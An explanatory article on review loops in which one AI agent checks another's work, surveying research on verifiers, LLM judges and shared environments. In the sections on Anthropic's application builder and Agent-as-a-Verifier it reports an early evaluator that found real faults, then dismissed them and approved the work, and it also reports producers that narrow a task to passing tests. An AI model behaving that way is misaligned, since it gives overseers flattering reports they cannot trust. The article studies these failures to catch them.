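# Review of one AI agent's work by another, and the shared environment it needs

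## What is a review loop between AI agents?

In a review loop, one AI agent, the producer, does a task and another, the verifier, checks the result. Authors also call the verifier a critic, evaluator, judge or reviewer. When the verifier discovers a fault, it sends the producer a finding, which describes the fault and gives the evidence for it. The producer repairs the work and the verifier checks it again, until the verifier accepts the result or the loop reaches a preset limit. Most review loops so far have checked software, and most of the research is on those loops, but the work does not have to be code.

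An agent here is a language model that acts through tools. It issues a command, opens a file or clicks a button, uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it declares the task done. A language model by itself only produces output, so ordinary software, called the harness, has to carry out the commands and feed the results back. According to Bonamy and Choi's *Codex as a platform*, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex helps the model gather context, use tools, stay within configured boundaries and request approval, among other things. In a review loop, the harness also starts the verifier, passes its findings to the producer and decides when the loop is over. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, and this also applies to tests of a verifier.

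The environment is everything the work acts on and runs in, such as files, installed programs, databases, running services and web pages. Its state is its condition at a given moment, and the task is usually to change that state. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome of the task is whether the database contains a reservation. Much of a verifier's job is to look for places where the trajectory doesn't match the state.

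Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container where an agent can execute commands without touching other systems. For the verifier to inspect the state and not just the record, the two agents need a shared environment, either the same live one or a faithful copy. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of building checks into coding agents. They started every attempt in a fresh cloud sandbox and gave the verifier access to the producer's workspace once the producer had finished.

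### One loop, step by step

Suppose a shop keeps a database with a table of customers and a table of orders, and every order includes the number of the customer who placed it. Many customers appear in the customer table twice, so the shop tells the producer to merge the duplicate records. The producer writes a script that matches records by e-mail address and telephone number, keeps the older record of each pair and deletes the newer one. The producer then searches the customer table for duplicates, finds none and reports success.

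That report is accurate as far as it goes. The verifier starts with the task description and access to the database, and looks for other data that a merge could have damaged. Orders refer to customers, so it counts the orders whose customer no longer exists:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM customers);
```

The answer is 37. This database, unlike a stricter one, allows customers who still have orders to be deleted. The verifier returns the query, its result and a few of the order numbers, and explains that these orders point to deleted customers. It does not change the orders.

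The producer can check the verifier's finding by running the included query, which returns the same 37 orders. It then finds the cause in its script. When two records matched by e-mail, the script moved the orders to the surviving record before deleting the other one, but when they matched by telephone number, it deleted the other record without moving its orders. The producer looks up the surviving record for each pair in a log of the merges and points the 37 orders to the right customers.

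The verifier runs the query again and gets zero. Deleting the 37 orders would also have produced zero, so the verifier compares the number of orders with the number in a backup from before the merge, and checks the repaired orders against the customers' names in that backup. Both checks pass, and it accepts the work. If faults had remained after, say, three rounds, the harness would have stopped the loop and handed the unresolved findings to a person.

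Zhang and colleagues tested loops with this division of labour. Their verifier starts in a fresh context, without the producer's conversation. It receives the task specification, runs its own checks in the live sandbox and returns its findings to the producer for revision. It is not allowed to modify the deliverable. That restriction seems sensible even apart from the experiment, because nobody would have checked any repairs the verifier made.

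### Arrangements that resemble it

Many harnesses push an agent to check its own work. Zhang and colleagues classify checks by when they happen and who performs them. A harness can tell the agent at the start to test what it makes, remind it during the work to check recent changes, or send it back for another look when it tries to finish. In all three designs, the agent that did the work also checks it. In the researchers' tests, self-checking brought smaller average gains than a separate verifier, or similar gains at a higher cost. In their remaining design, a separate critic reviews the work before it is accepted, and only this design is a review loop in the sense used here.

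Whether a check is self-checking or review depends on who does it, regardless of how good the evidence is. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, describes how the agent in the code editor Cursor handles a change to a user interface: it writes the code, starts the application, takes a screenshot and compares the picture with what it intended. Meiklejohn thinks this is much stronger than rereading the code, since the picture shows the work in a different form. It is still self-checking, because the agent that wrote the code also checks it. The producer's search for duplicates in the invented case was self-checking too, and it failed in a typical way, by testing for exactly what the producer had set out to do.

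An LLM judge is a language model that has no tools and gives a verdict on text or images that someone supplies. If the shop had shown such a judge the producer's script, the judge might well have noticed the missing step for telephone matches, but it could not have counted the stranded orders. That limitation may hardly matter for a short script, but it matters more for work spread over many files and services. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, agents that could act in the environment consistently outperformed judges that only read.

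In another related arrangement, one agent approves another agent's proposed actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether a command may cross the sandbox boundary. This is a narrower job than judging finished work.

In a review loop, the harness can treat the verifier's findings as advice, which the producer may ignore, or it can block the work until the verifier passes it. Meiklejohn calls a blocking check a structural gate and considers it the strongest pattern.

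### Where the idea comes from

Engineers separated building from checking long before language models existed. In critical software, this practice is called independent verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes verification as checking whether a team is building the product right, meaning according to its requirements, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product, meaning the one the mission and customer need. In the invented case, a customer table without duplicates would pass verification because it meets the literal requirement, but validation would also check whether the shop can tell who placed which order.

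NASA uses a definition of independence from the engineering association IEEE, which distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. These roughly mean a separate expert judgement, a separate chain of command and a separate budget. Verifier agents usually have technical independence at most, because the same team usually configures both agents, chooses their instructions and pays for them.

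The feedback part of the loop is also old. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) says in its chapter on critical software that the greatest value of independent checking comes from the interaction between developers and checkers, who work in parallel while the checkers give constant feedback. It describes the number of discrepancies found as an important measure of success, but not the only one.

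Ordinary programming teams do a lighter version of this in code review. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase (a "pull request" or "merge request"), a colleague reads it and leaves comments, the programmer responds, and the cycle repeats until the change goes in. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the median wait for a first review in the company's own projects was often measured in hours. Such delays are one reason to give the job to software.

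Early multi-agent systems built on language models copied the roles of a software company, including the reviewer. According to Meiklejohn's survey, ChatDev relies on a reviewer agent and a compiler, and MetaGPT relies on a quality assurance agent whose unit tests either pass or fail.

Another line of work began with the problem of supervising models. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to read a question and its answer and write a critique pointing out errors in the answer. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code. It worked from the text alone, whereas the contractors could run the programs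 and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. CriticGPT's critiques went to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training, not back to ChatGPT for repair, so this was not yet a review loop. But it showed that a language model in 2024 could find useful things to report about another model's code.

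*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a judge with access to the files. Three open-source coding agents attempted 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three human experts judged the results and then debated until they reached a consensus, which took 86.5 hours altogether. An agent judged the same results by mapping the project, locating the files relevant to each requirement and reading them. It agreed with the human consensus on about 90% of the requirements, compared with about 70% for an LLM judge. It took about two hours and cost about 31 dollars.

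Zhuge and colleagues note that the agreement figures favor any strict judge. One of the coding agents met so few requirements that an LLM judge could reach 84% agreement on its work mostly by failing it. On the other two coding agents, where failing most of the work raised agreement less, the agent judge still clearly outperformed the LLM judge. Zhuge and colleagues built the agent judge for evaluation and mention only as a future possibility that an agent could use such judgements to fix its own solutions. Later review loops do this.

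### How common it is

Some teams already run the complete loop. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product at OpenAI. Codex wrote all of its code, about a million lines and 1,500 pull requests in five months. The engineers instruct Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents, respond to the comments and repeat this until all the agent reviewers approve. Human review is optional. This is a team's account of its own work, and Lopopolo warns that the approach depends on tools built for that codebase.

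More often, the reviewer is an agent, but who writes the code and who repairs it varies. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic code review as autonomous agents commenting on pull requests, and describes it as increasingly part of development work. The definition doesn't specify who writes or repairs the code. At Cloudflare, up to seven specialised agents examine a merge request when an engineer opens it, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and posts a single comment. The company has run this system on tens of thousands of merge requests. OpenAI said in an account of a December 2025 event that Codex reviews every pull request inside the company.

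The broadest figure comes from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, reported in November 2026 by Kerner (2026) in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This includes agents that reread their own code as well as agents that check another's, so the share with a review loop between agents is probably lower. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Most respondents (82%) also said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the codebase.

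Activity records show a similar pattern without relying on answers to a vendor's survey. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed data on more than 700 companies from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks software work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, a second-hand report based on Ars Technica, 80% of those companies used some AI tool for code review by March 2026, but agents left only 23.3% of all review comments and accounted for 10.8% of merge requests. Most review in that sample therefore still involved a person as author, reviewer or both.

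## How does a verifying agent check another agent's work?

A verifier can read the work, run existing tests, write new probes, work out the right answer itself, or use the finished product as a user would. These checks are listed roughly in order of how much evidence they give, but a careful verifier combines several. Nearly all the measurements come from programming tasks, where the work is usually a patch (a set of edits to existing code).

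### Reading the result

Reading the work takes the fewest resources of any check, because the verifier doesn't need a machine that can run it. A verifier that only reads can catch a wrong formula or a misspelled name, but it often misses omissions, because a patch shows the lines that changed without indicating which others should have.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLM judges detect defects in coding agents' patches. The agents tried to fix real issues in open-source projects, and each project's official tests, which the agents never saw, were used to decide which attempts were correct. Of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, and 76 of those lacked some required behavior. The judges came from smaller or earlier model tiers than GPT-5.4. On a small set with nine omissions, the smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all nine. GPT-4.1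 caught only about a quarter of the defects. Reading the agent's full trajectory didn't solve the problem either.

One case concerns Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The issue asked for a certain setting to reject anything other than true or false. The agent added a guard that rejects any value not in `(True, False)`, and wrote a test for it. The guard is in the right place and reads well, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the guard lets 1 through. A reader who knows Python well might notice this, but a verifier can find the error by running the code with the number 1, even if it missed the problem when reading the code.

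Telling a judge to look for missing work mostly makes it reject more work, including acceptable work. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised but unchecked list of changes, requirements and possible gaps, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. Judges did much better when given the results of the official tests: five of six improved on both counts, and two classified all 122 remaining attempts correctly. The same tests defined which attempts were correct, so these results are less impressive than they sound, but they do show that even a weak judge can use a decisive check when given one.

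An exploratory experiment in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests that reading a patch without running tests adds little. Agents reviewed finished patches and were told not to run tests. The original patches solved 33 of 44 tasks, and the patches after an ordinary review solved 32. The sample was small, and the review started with the conversation from the first pass, so it was closer to self-checking than to independent review.

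The weakest way to check work by reading is to read only the producer's final message. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on personal-assistant tasks such as auditing someone's subscriptions. It used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a verifier finds most of the failures and raises few false alarms. A judge that read only the assistant's reply scored 0.65, while the researchers' own verifier, which could query the final state and the trajectory, scored 0.96 with the same model.

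### Running the tests that exist

Most software projects come with tests, small programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected one. Tests are quick to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they need a working copy of the software. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes setting up that copy as a main burden of checking code by running it.

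A failed test is usually good evidence of a fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence of correctness, because the test covers only cases that somebody chose in advance. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the code a patch affects from tests that run it but accept behavior that is only superficially right. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to change `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and depends on `escape()`. The project's test checked only what `escape()` returned, so a patch passed without making the necessary change to `urlize()`.

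Two studies give rather different figures for how often patches pass the tests but are still faulty. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what the code must do, to 500 real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still violated the specification on some input. In *SecProbe* (2026), which covers repairs of security flaws, experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The difference in methods explains at least part of the gap. A formal specification covers every permitted input, including ones that few users would ever supply, while the experts saw only patches on which two LLM judges strongly disagreed, so they may have missed other incomplete patches.

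It also matters who wrote the tests. The agent that wrote the faulty Django guard also wrote a test for it, which didn't expose the problem with the number 1. The shop's producer had the same blind spot when it searched only for duplicates.

### Writing new probes

A verifier can instead write probes for cases that the existing tests leave out. It starts from the requirement, thinks of an input that a plausible but wrong solution would mishandle, and tries that input. In the shop example, the query for orders without a customer was such a probe. *SWE-ABS* searches for these cases systematically by first writing wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writing tests that reject them. This method is designed to strengthen a benchmark and needs a correct patch for comparison, which a verifier in ordinary use rarely has.

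New tests can also be faulty and may pass whatever the code does, so Guo and colleagues first run each one on the old code. They keep it only if it fails because the requested behavior is missing, not because of a set-up error. Then they run it on the patched code. A test that failed before the patch and passes after it has at least detected a relevant change.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the test checks the right thing, or all of it. Guo and colleagues combined such tests with automatic code analysis and sent unresolved cases to an LLM judge. On 121 attempts by GPT-5.4, this procedure caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. Most of the false rejections came from the cases sent to the judge. I would not call that usable as a gate, though a stronger verifier that could investigate the unresolved cases itself might do better.

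### Recomputing the expected answer

Every probe needs an expected result, and an agent may be tempted to get it by running the code and recording the output. A prompt reproduced in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes this as the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review. It instructs the agent to derive the expected result from the requirement, then write a throwaway script that compares that result with the code's output. The prompt is for an agent re-examining its own patch, but a separate verifier can make the same mistake.

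In the shop's case, the verifier could work out how many different customers are in the backup from before the merge and compare that with the number in the new table. This would catch a script that skipped some records or deleted too many, but it might not catch a mistake in the matching rule. If a father and son share a telephone number and both agents treat a shared number as proof of a duplicate, their counts will agree and both will be wrong. Recomputation is therefore most informative when the verifier uses a different method. It can also take as much work as the original task, unless the answer is easier to check than to find, as with the solution of an equation.

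### Using the program as a user would

Every part of a program can pass its tests while the program as a whole doesn't work, for instance because nobody connected the "save" button to the function that saves. To find such faults, a verifier has to run the program and use it. For web applications, it typically controls a browser, where it can click, type and take screenshots.

Finding defects in another agent's work was hard for the models of late 2025 and early 2026. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 100 web applications with an AI tool and had people record their defects. Agents then received each application and the request behind it, wrote a checklist, and tested each item in a browser. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 of the ten models, at 0.26. It found a third of the defects, and only about a quarter of its fault reports on the listed items were right.

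The agents' checklists covered less than 70% of what the human testers had listed. They were weakest on unstated requirements, such as preventing two people from booking the same meeting room at the same time. When the researchers supplied the human checklist, GPT-5.1 found 63% of the defects, so deciding what to test was a large part of the difficulty. The agents also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear sign of failure, and they mistook slow loading for a fault. The scoring is a little harsh because it gives no credit for real defects the human testers hadn't listed.

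### Anthropic's application builder

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, built a review loop around this last kind of check and described it in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). His harness turns a request of one to four sentences into a complete web application. A planner expands the request into a product specification, a generator (the producer) writes the application, and an evaluator (the verifier) tests it. All three are Claude models with different instructions.

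The planner leaves out most technical detail on purpose, because a mistake at that stage would carry over into everything built on it. But a specification that asks for a "level editor" doesn't define when the editor is finished. In the first version of the harness, the generator builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and it negotiates a contract with the evaluator before each sprint to settle this. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree, before the generator writes any code. The contract for the level editor of a game-making program had 27 criteria.

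The agents communicate through files. One writes a file, and the other answers in the same file or a new one. One advantage is that the evaluator still has the exact wording of the contract when it starts testing.

After each sprint, the evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and checks it against the criteria. It also tests the application's programming interface and the contents of its database. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails, even if the others are high, and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

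Rajasekaran reports that the generator could act on the evaluator's findings without investigating further. One criterion for the game maker was that a user could fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, and that the function for filling the area existed but didn't run properly when the user released the button. It also found that a request to reorder the frames of an animation returned an error because the server parsed the word "reorder" in the address as a frame number.

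Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for the game maker to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the games didn't respond to the player's input. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and it produced a game he could play. His character still overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the level.

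The evaluator can't be credited with the whole difference, because the harness also had a planner, which turned the sentence into 16 features across ten sprints, and it spent far more computation on writing code. Rajasekaran did not report a run of the same harness without the evaluator.

The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler problems. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before he found its grading reasonable. Even then, it missed small layout problems and faults in deeply nested features. Still, he thinks making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

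When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, he simplified the harness so that the generator worked without sprints and the evaluator tested the application only after a complete build. He asked this version to build a browser-based music production program, which took just under four hours and cost about $124. The evaluator found the kind of gaps that a screenshot would not show. In the first round, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the recording button switched on and off but didn't capture sound from the microphone.

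The evaluator's three rounds cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rounds of further building that followed its feedback cost $42.77, so repairs are probably a bigger concern than checks when budgeting for a review loop.

The evaluator could not hear the music. It could check that a control existed and responded, but the loop was less useful for judging whether a song sounded good. Visual taste was easier to evaluate. In an earlier experiment with web page design, Rajasekaran gave the evaluator written criteria for qualities such as originality, along with examples he had graded himself. The pages generally improved over 5 to 15 rounds, although he sometimes preferred one from a middle round. But even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the first-round pages were better than those from a model without the criteria, so some of the benefit of a review loop may come from writing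 down what good work is.

Rajasekaran concludes that the evaluator is worth using only when a task is beyond what the producer does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, his applications were at that limit, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work unaided, and on those parts the evaluator was unnecessary. That seems right to me, and it means teams should reconsider the evaluator whenever they change models. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of case reports by one engineer who designed the harness, tuned the evaluator to his own judgement and assessed the results himself. A controlled trial would need many requests, repeated runs and assessors who didn't know which harness had produced each program.

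### Turning claims into evidence that others can replay

The early evaluator that excused the faults it found had a flawed structure because the same model collected the evidence and decided the verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks. Six LLM roles propose, run and audit checks, and an ordinary program computes the verdict from the results by fixed rules, so none of the roles can pass the work on its own authority.

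The first role turns the producer's work into a graph of claims, in which each claim points to the ones it relies on. It does this before anyone runs a check, so the results can't influence what the verifier decides to test. The last claim in the graph is that the delivered work does what the task required.

A second role turns each claim into obligations, which are conditions that someone can check. If the conditions for a claim c are φ₁ to φₙ, they should together be enough to establish it:

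φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c

For the final claim, this role sees only the task and some information about the starting state, not the producer's account or the delivered files. The producer therefore can't quietly narrow the task to something like "the provided tests pass".

A third role, the critic, looks for situations in which every condition on the list holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails. For example, the claim might be that the shop's merge is correct, and the conditions that no duplicates remain and that every order belongs to an existing customer. Deleting the 37 stranded orders would satisfy both conditions, so the critic could ask for another, that no orders have disappeared. If the list also required the customer table to shrink by exactly half, the critic could object that a correct merge might not do that.

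One of the remaining roles proposes a procedure for checking the obligation, such as a test, a file inspection, a calculation or a formal proof. Another runs it. The last checks that the procedure can establish whether the obligation is met and that the run followed it, and can order a repeat. The system saves the inputs, results and anything else needed for someone who doubts the verdict to repeat the check.

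The five verdicts are "verified", "supported", "partial", "unverified" and "refuted". Under the fixed rules, a check that crashes or times out never counts in favor of the work. If the only support for the final claim comes from the trajectory, not from a check of the delivered state, the verdict is "unverified". A "refuted" verdict requires conclusive evidence.

Sun and colleagues describe one refutation in detail. The task was to write a fast function that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and a matching eigenvector v, meaning a vector that A only stretches, by the factor λ. The required test was that Av and λv be nearly equal. For matrices with two rows, the producer used a formula in which one component of v is λ − a, where a is the top-left entry. That formula is valid in exact arithmetic, but computers round. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with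 −5.4 × 10²³ in both places of the top row and numbers smaller than 1 in the bottom row. There, the computed λ rounds to exactly a, so λ − a becomes zero and the two sides differ:

Av = (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53)

λv = (5.44 × 10²³, 0)

The benchmark had given this solution full marks. Its two correctness tests used the same one random matrix for each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. The counterexample is extreme, and I doubt many users would run into it. But it shows that the solution violates the condition stated in the task, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying two small arrays.

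For the main experiment, the researchers used 445 recorded attempts, five at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The verifier had to pick the best attempt at each task. It had no access to the original machines, so the researchers rebuilt their final states by replaying the recorded commands. The choice mattered only for the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts.

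| Method of choosing | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the trajectory, same model | 74 | 24 |
| Scores from the trajectory, best published setting | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier leads the scoring method by six tasks when both use the same model, but leads that method's best published result by only about two. The counting rule may also help Agent-as-a-Verifier. If several attempts tie for first place, a task counts as solved when any of them passed, and a system with a few broad verdicts probably produces more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

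In two of the six failures, the decisive checks could not run in the verifier's sandbox. In two others, the verifier rejected the only passing attempt because it read a clause too literally. One of these solutions had imported a standard Python module that the task didn't name. In the last two, the verifier accepted failing work because it used the state the producer left behind as its standard of correctness. It made the same mistake in a separately analysed attempt, despite an elaborate system for collecting evidence. The task was to rank documents by similarity and deliver the fifth, and the verifier confirmed the answer against the producer's own ranking, which was wrong. A stronger model in the same roles avoided the mistake in that attempt, but still made it in one of the other two cases.

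Sun and colleagues also let the verifier send counterexamples to a producer while it was still working. With this feedback, the producer solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and it improved on two other benchmarks. They ran each task only once per condition. The verifier increased the running time roughly tenfold. In the selection experiment, producing an attempt took about three minutes and certifying it took tens of minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a database migration, but hardly for every small edit.

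### What a usable finding contains

Whatever check the verifier used, the producer has to be able to act on the result. A usable finding contains the requirement, the probe, the observed result and the expected one. The finding about animation frames from Rajasekaran's game maker can be set out like this:

- **Requirement:** a user can change the order of animation frames through the programming interface.
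- **Probe:** send a request to the address for reordering frames.
- **Observed:** the server returns error 422 and complains that it can't read the text as a whole number.
- **Expected:** the server accepts the request and saves the new order.

In its actual finding, the evaluator also named the cause, the order in which the code defined two addresses. A diagnosis or suggested repair can save the producer time, but it is less certain than the observation, and the producer should feel free to reject it.

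The format also works outside programming. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to update a savings report, in which the total for Amazon purchases must match the account data. The verifier reads $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the assistant had retrieved. Before it can use either figure, it has to say exactly where the figure comes from, and a separate step checks that source. If the step can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. This protects the producer from findings that the verifier has made up.

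Of the four parts, the expected result is the easiest for a verifier to get wrong, because it depends on how the verifier interprets the requirement. When the expected result appears next to the requirement, the producer can see that interpretation and dispute it. With the solution that used an extra Python module, the producer could have checked "Import only the three named modules" against the task and contested it, whereas a bare "fail" might have led it to rewrite code that was already correct.

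## Why does the verifier need access to the producer's environment?

A task for an agent usually describes a condition that should hold afterwards, such as the duplicates being gone, the file being in the right folder, or the button working. Whether the producer fulfilled the task depends on the state of the environment. The producer's final message and trajectory only describe how it tried to reach the required state, and they can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a command failing without an error message, an edit staying unsaved, or a script working but also damaging something else.

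A trajectory is better evidence than a message because it includes tool results, which come from the environment. But the producer decided what to look at and when. The shop's producer searched only for duplicates, so its trajectory contains nothing about orders without a customer. A verifier with access to the same database can check what the producer didn't.

### The shop's database at three levels of access

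Suppose the verifier receives only the producer's final message, in which the producer says it merged the duplicate customers and that a search finds no more. The verifier can compare this with the request, notice that the producer didn't mention orders, and ask about them. But it can't confirm any of the producer's claims, even those that are true.

With the trajectory, the verifier can read the script and the empty search result. These give it decent evidence that the duplicates are gone, and it may notice that the script lacks a step for telephone matches. If the script tried to delete a customer in one of those cases who still had orders, the result depends on the database. Some databases refuse the deletion, others delete the orders too, and the shop's database keeps the orders but leaves them without a valid customer. A refusal would appear in the trajectory as an error, but the other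 two outcomes look the same there unless the producer queried the orders. The verifier can report a well-founded suspicion, but it can't tell whether the mistake affected 37 orders or none.

With access to the live database, the verifier runs one query and gets 37. To check the repair, it also needs the backup from before the merge. When the task is to change something, the verifier should therefore have access to the earlier state as well as the final one.

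The verifier can't check everything from the final state either. If the shop had told the producer to make a backup before deleting anything, the verifier could see that a backup exists, but the trajectory is the natural place to check that it was made first. In their comparison of verifiers for personal assistants, Sanayei and colleagues call such requirements process criteria. One example is whether the assistant consulted a particular bank account before it reported a total. Of their 2,586 criteria, 411 were process criteria.

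Their results suggest that most of the benefit comes from the state, and less from adding the trajectory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two verifiers that could use the state but not the trajectory each reached an F1 of 0.92, far above the 0.65 of the judge that read only the reply and close to the 0.96 of the researchers' own verifier, which had both sources. On process criteria alone, the researchers' verifier scored 0.97 and the better of the other two scored 0.90. The trajectory mattered more in a smaller test that included faults planted by the researchers, many of which were visible only in the trajectory. Without it, their verifier's score fell by 0.15.

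These verifiers also differ in design, so access doesn't explain every gap in their scores. Agent-as-a-Judge, which Zhuge and colleagues had built for programming tasks, could inspect both state and trajectory but scored 0.52, lower than the judge that saw only the reply.

The planted faults included silent write failures, in which the assistant takes an action that should change the state but doesn't. Sanayei and colleagues scored each verifier by the share of faulty runs it caught minus the share of clean runs it wrongly flagged. On this fault, their own verifier scored 1.00, as did one that compared the state before and after. A judge that read the full trajectory without seeing the state scored −0.20, meaning it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. A verifier that had both the state and the full trajectory still scored −0.10. The verifier needs access to the state, but it also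 has to compare the state with the trajectory.

### The same judge with and without tools

A more direct test gives one model the same work to judge with and without tools. *AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, does this with 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts by agents, each with a label for success or failure. The tasks come from three domains:

- **Search:** an agent answers a question from the web, such as which films opened on the same day in China and the United States. The judge can open the cited pages and search for others.
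- **Data systems:** an agent reorganises files or changes records in Postgres, a common database program.
- **Graphical programs:** an agent edits slides, text documents or spreadsheets by clicking and typing.

For data systems and graphical programs, the researchers replayed the recorded actions to rebuild each final state, which the judge could then explore. People checked most of the labels, but six language models labeled 27 of the search attempts by majority vote.

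The benchmark scores judges by F1, calculated here for successful attempts. Precision, P, is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. Recall, R, is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the paper multiplies the result by 100. Sanayei and colleagues calculate F1 for failures instead, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable.

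| Work judged | Attempts | GPT-5-mini without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
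| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| **Average of the seven** | 516 | **59.0 → 72.4** | **64.5 → 77.3** |

Both models improved on every kind of work, by about 13 points on average. GPT-5-mini's gain ranged from 31 points on slides to less than 2 on Postgres. The average gives the 24 text documents the same weight as the 156 deep searches. Weighting by the number of attempts lowers GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek's slightly to almost 14.

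The spread probably comes partly from differences in how much the record shows. One task was to move an image to the right side of a slide. The recorded attempt is a list of clicks and drags at screen coordinates, and a judge with only that list has to guess what each click hit. The judge with tools looked up the image's position in the open program and found it 930 pixels from the left edge of the screen. The slide's centre was at about 834, so the task was done. Database commands are much easier to follow from the record alone, so a live check adds less.

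Some of the starting scores are very low. Half of the attempts in the three office programs succeeded, so a judge that accepted everything would score 67. GPT-5-mini without tools scored below that on all three.

F1 also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. On slides, tools reduced GPT-5-mini's false rejections from 67% of successful attempts to 29%, but its false acceptances stayed at around 15% of failed ones. On spreadsheets, its false acceptances dropped from 37% to 9%. DeepSeek accepted about half of the failed file tasks with or without tools, and on deep web searches it accepted more failures with tools (36%) than without (21%). These rates matter more than the average for a review loop, because a false rejection leads to another round of work, while a false acceptance ends the loop with the fault still in place.

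Raising the limit on DeepSeek's turns with the environment improved its F1 in every kind of work the researchers tried. The first few extra turns brought the largest gains, and slides and text documents benefited most from a long investigation. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, rose to 76.0 at medium, and fell to 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek did about equally well with and without its thinking mode.

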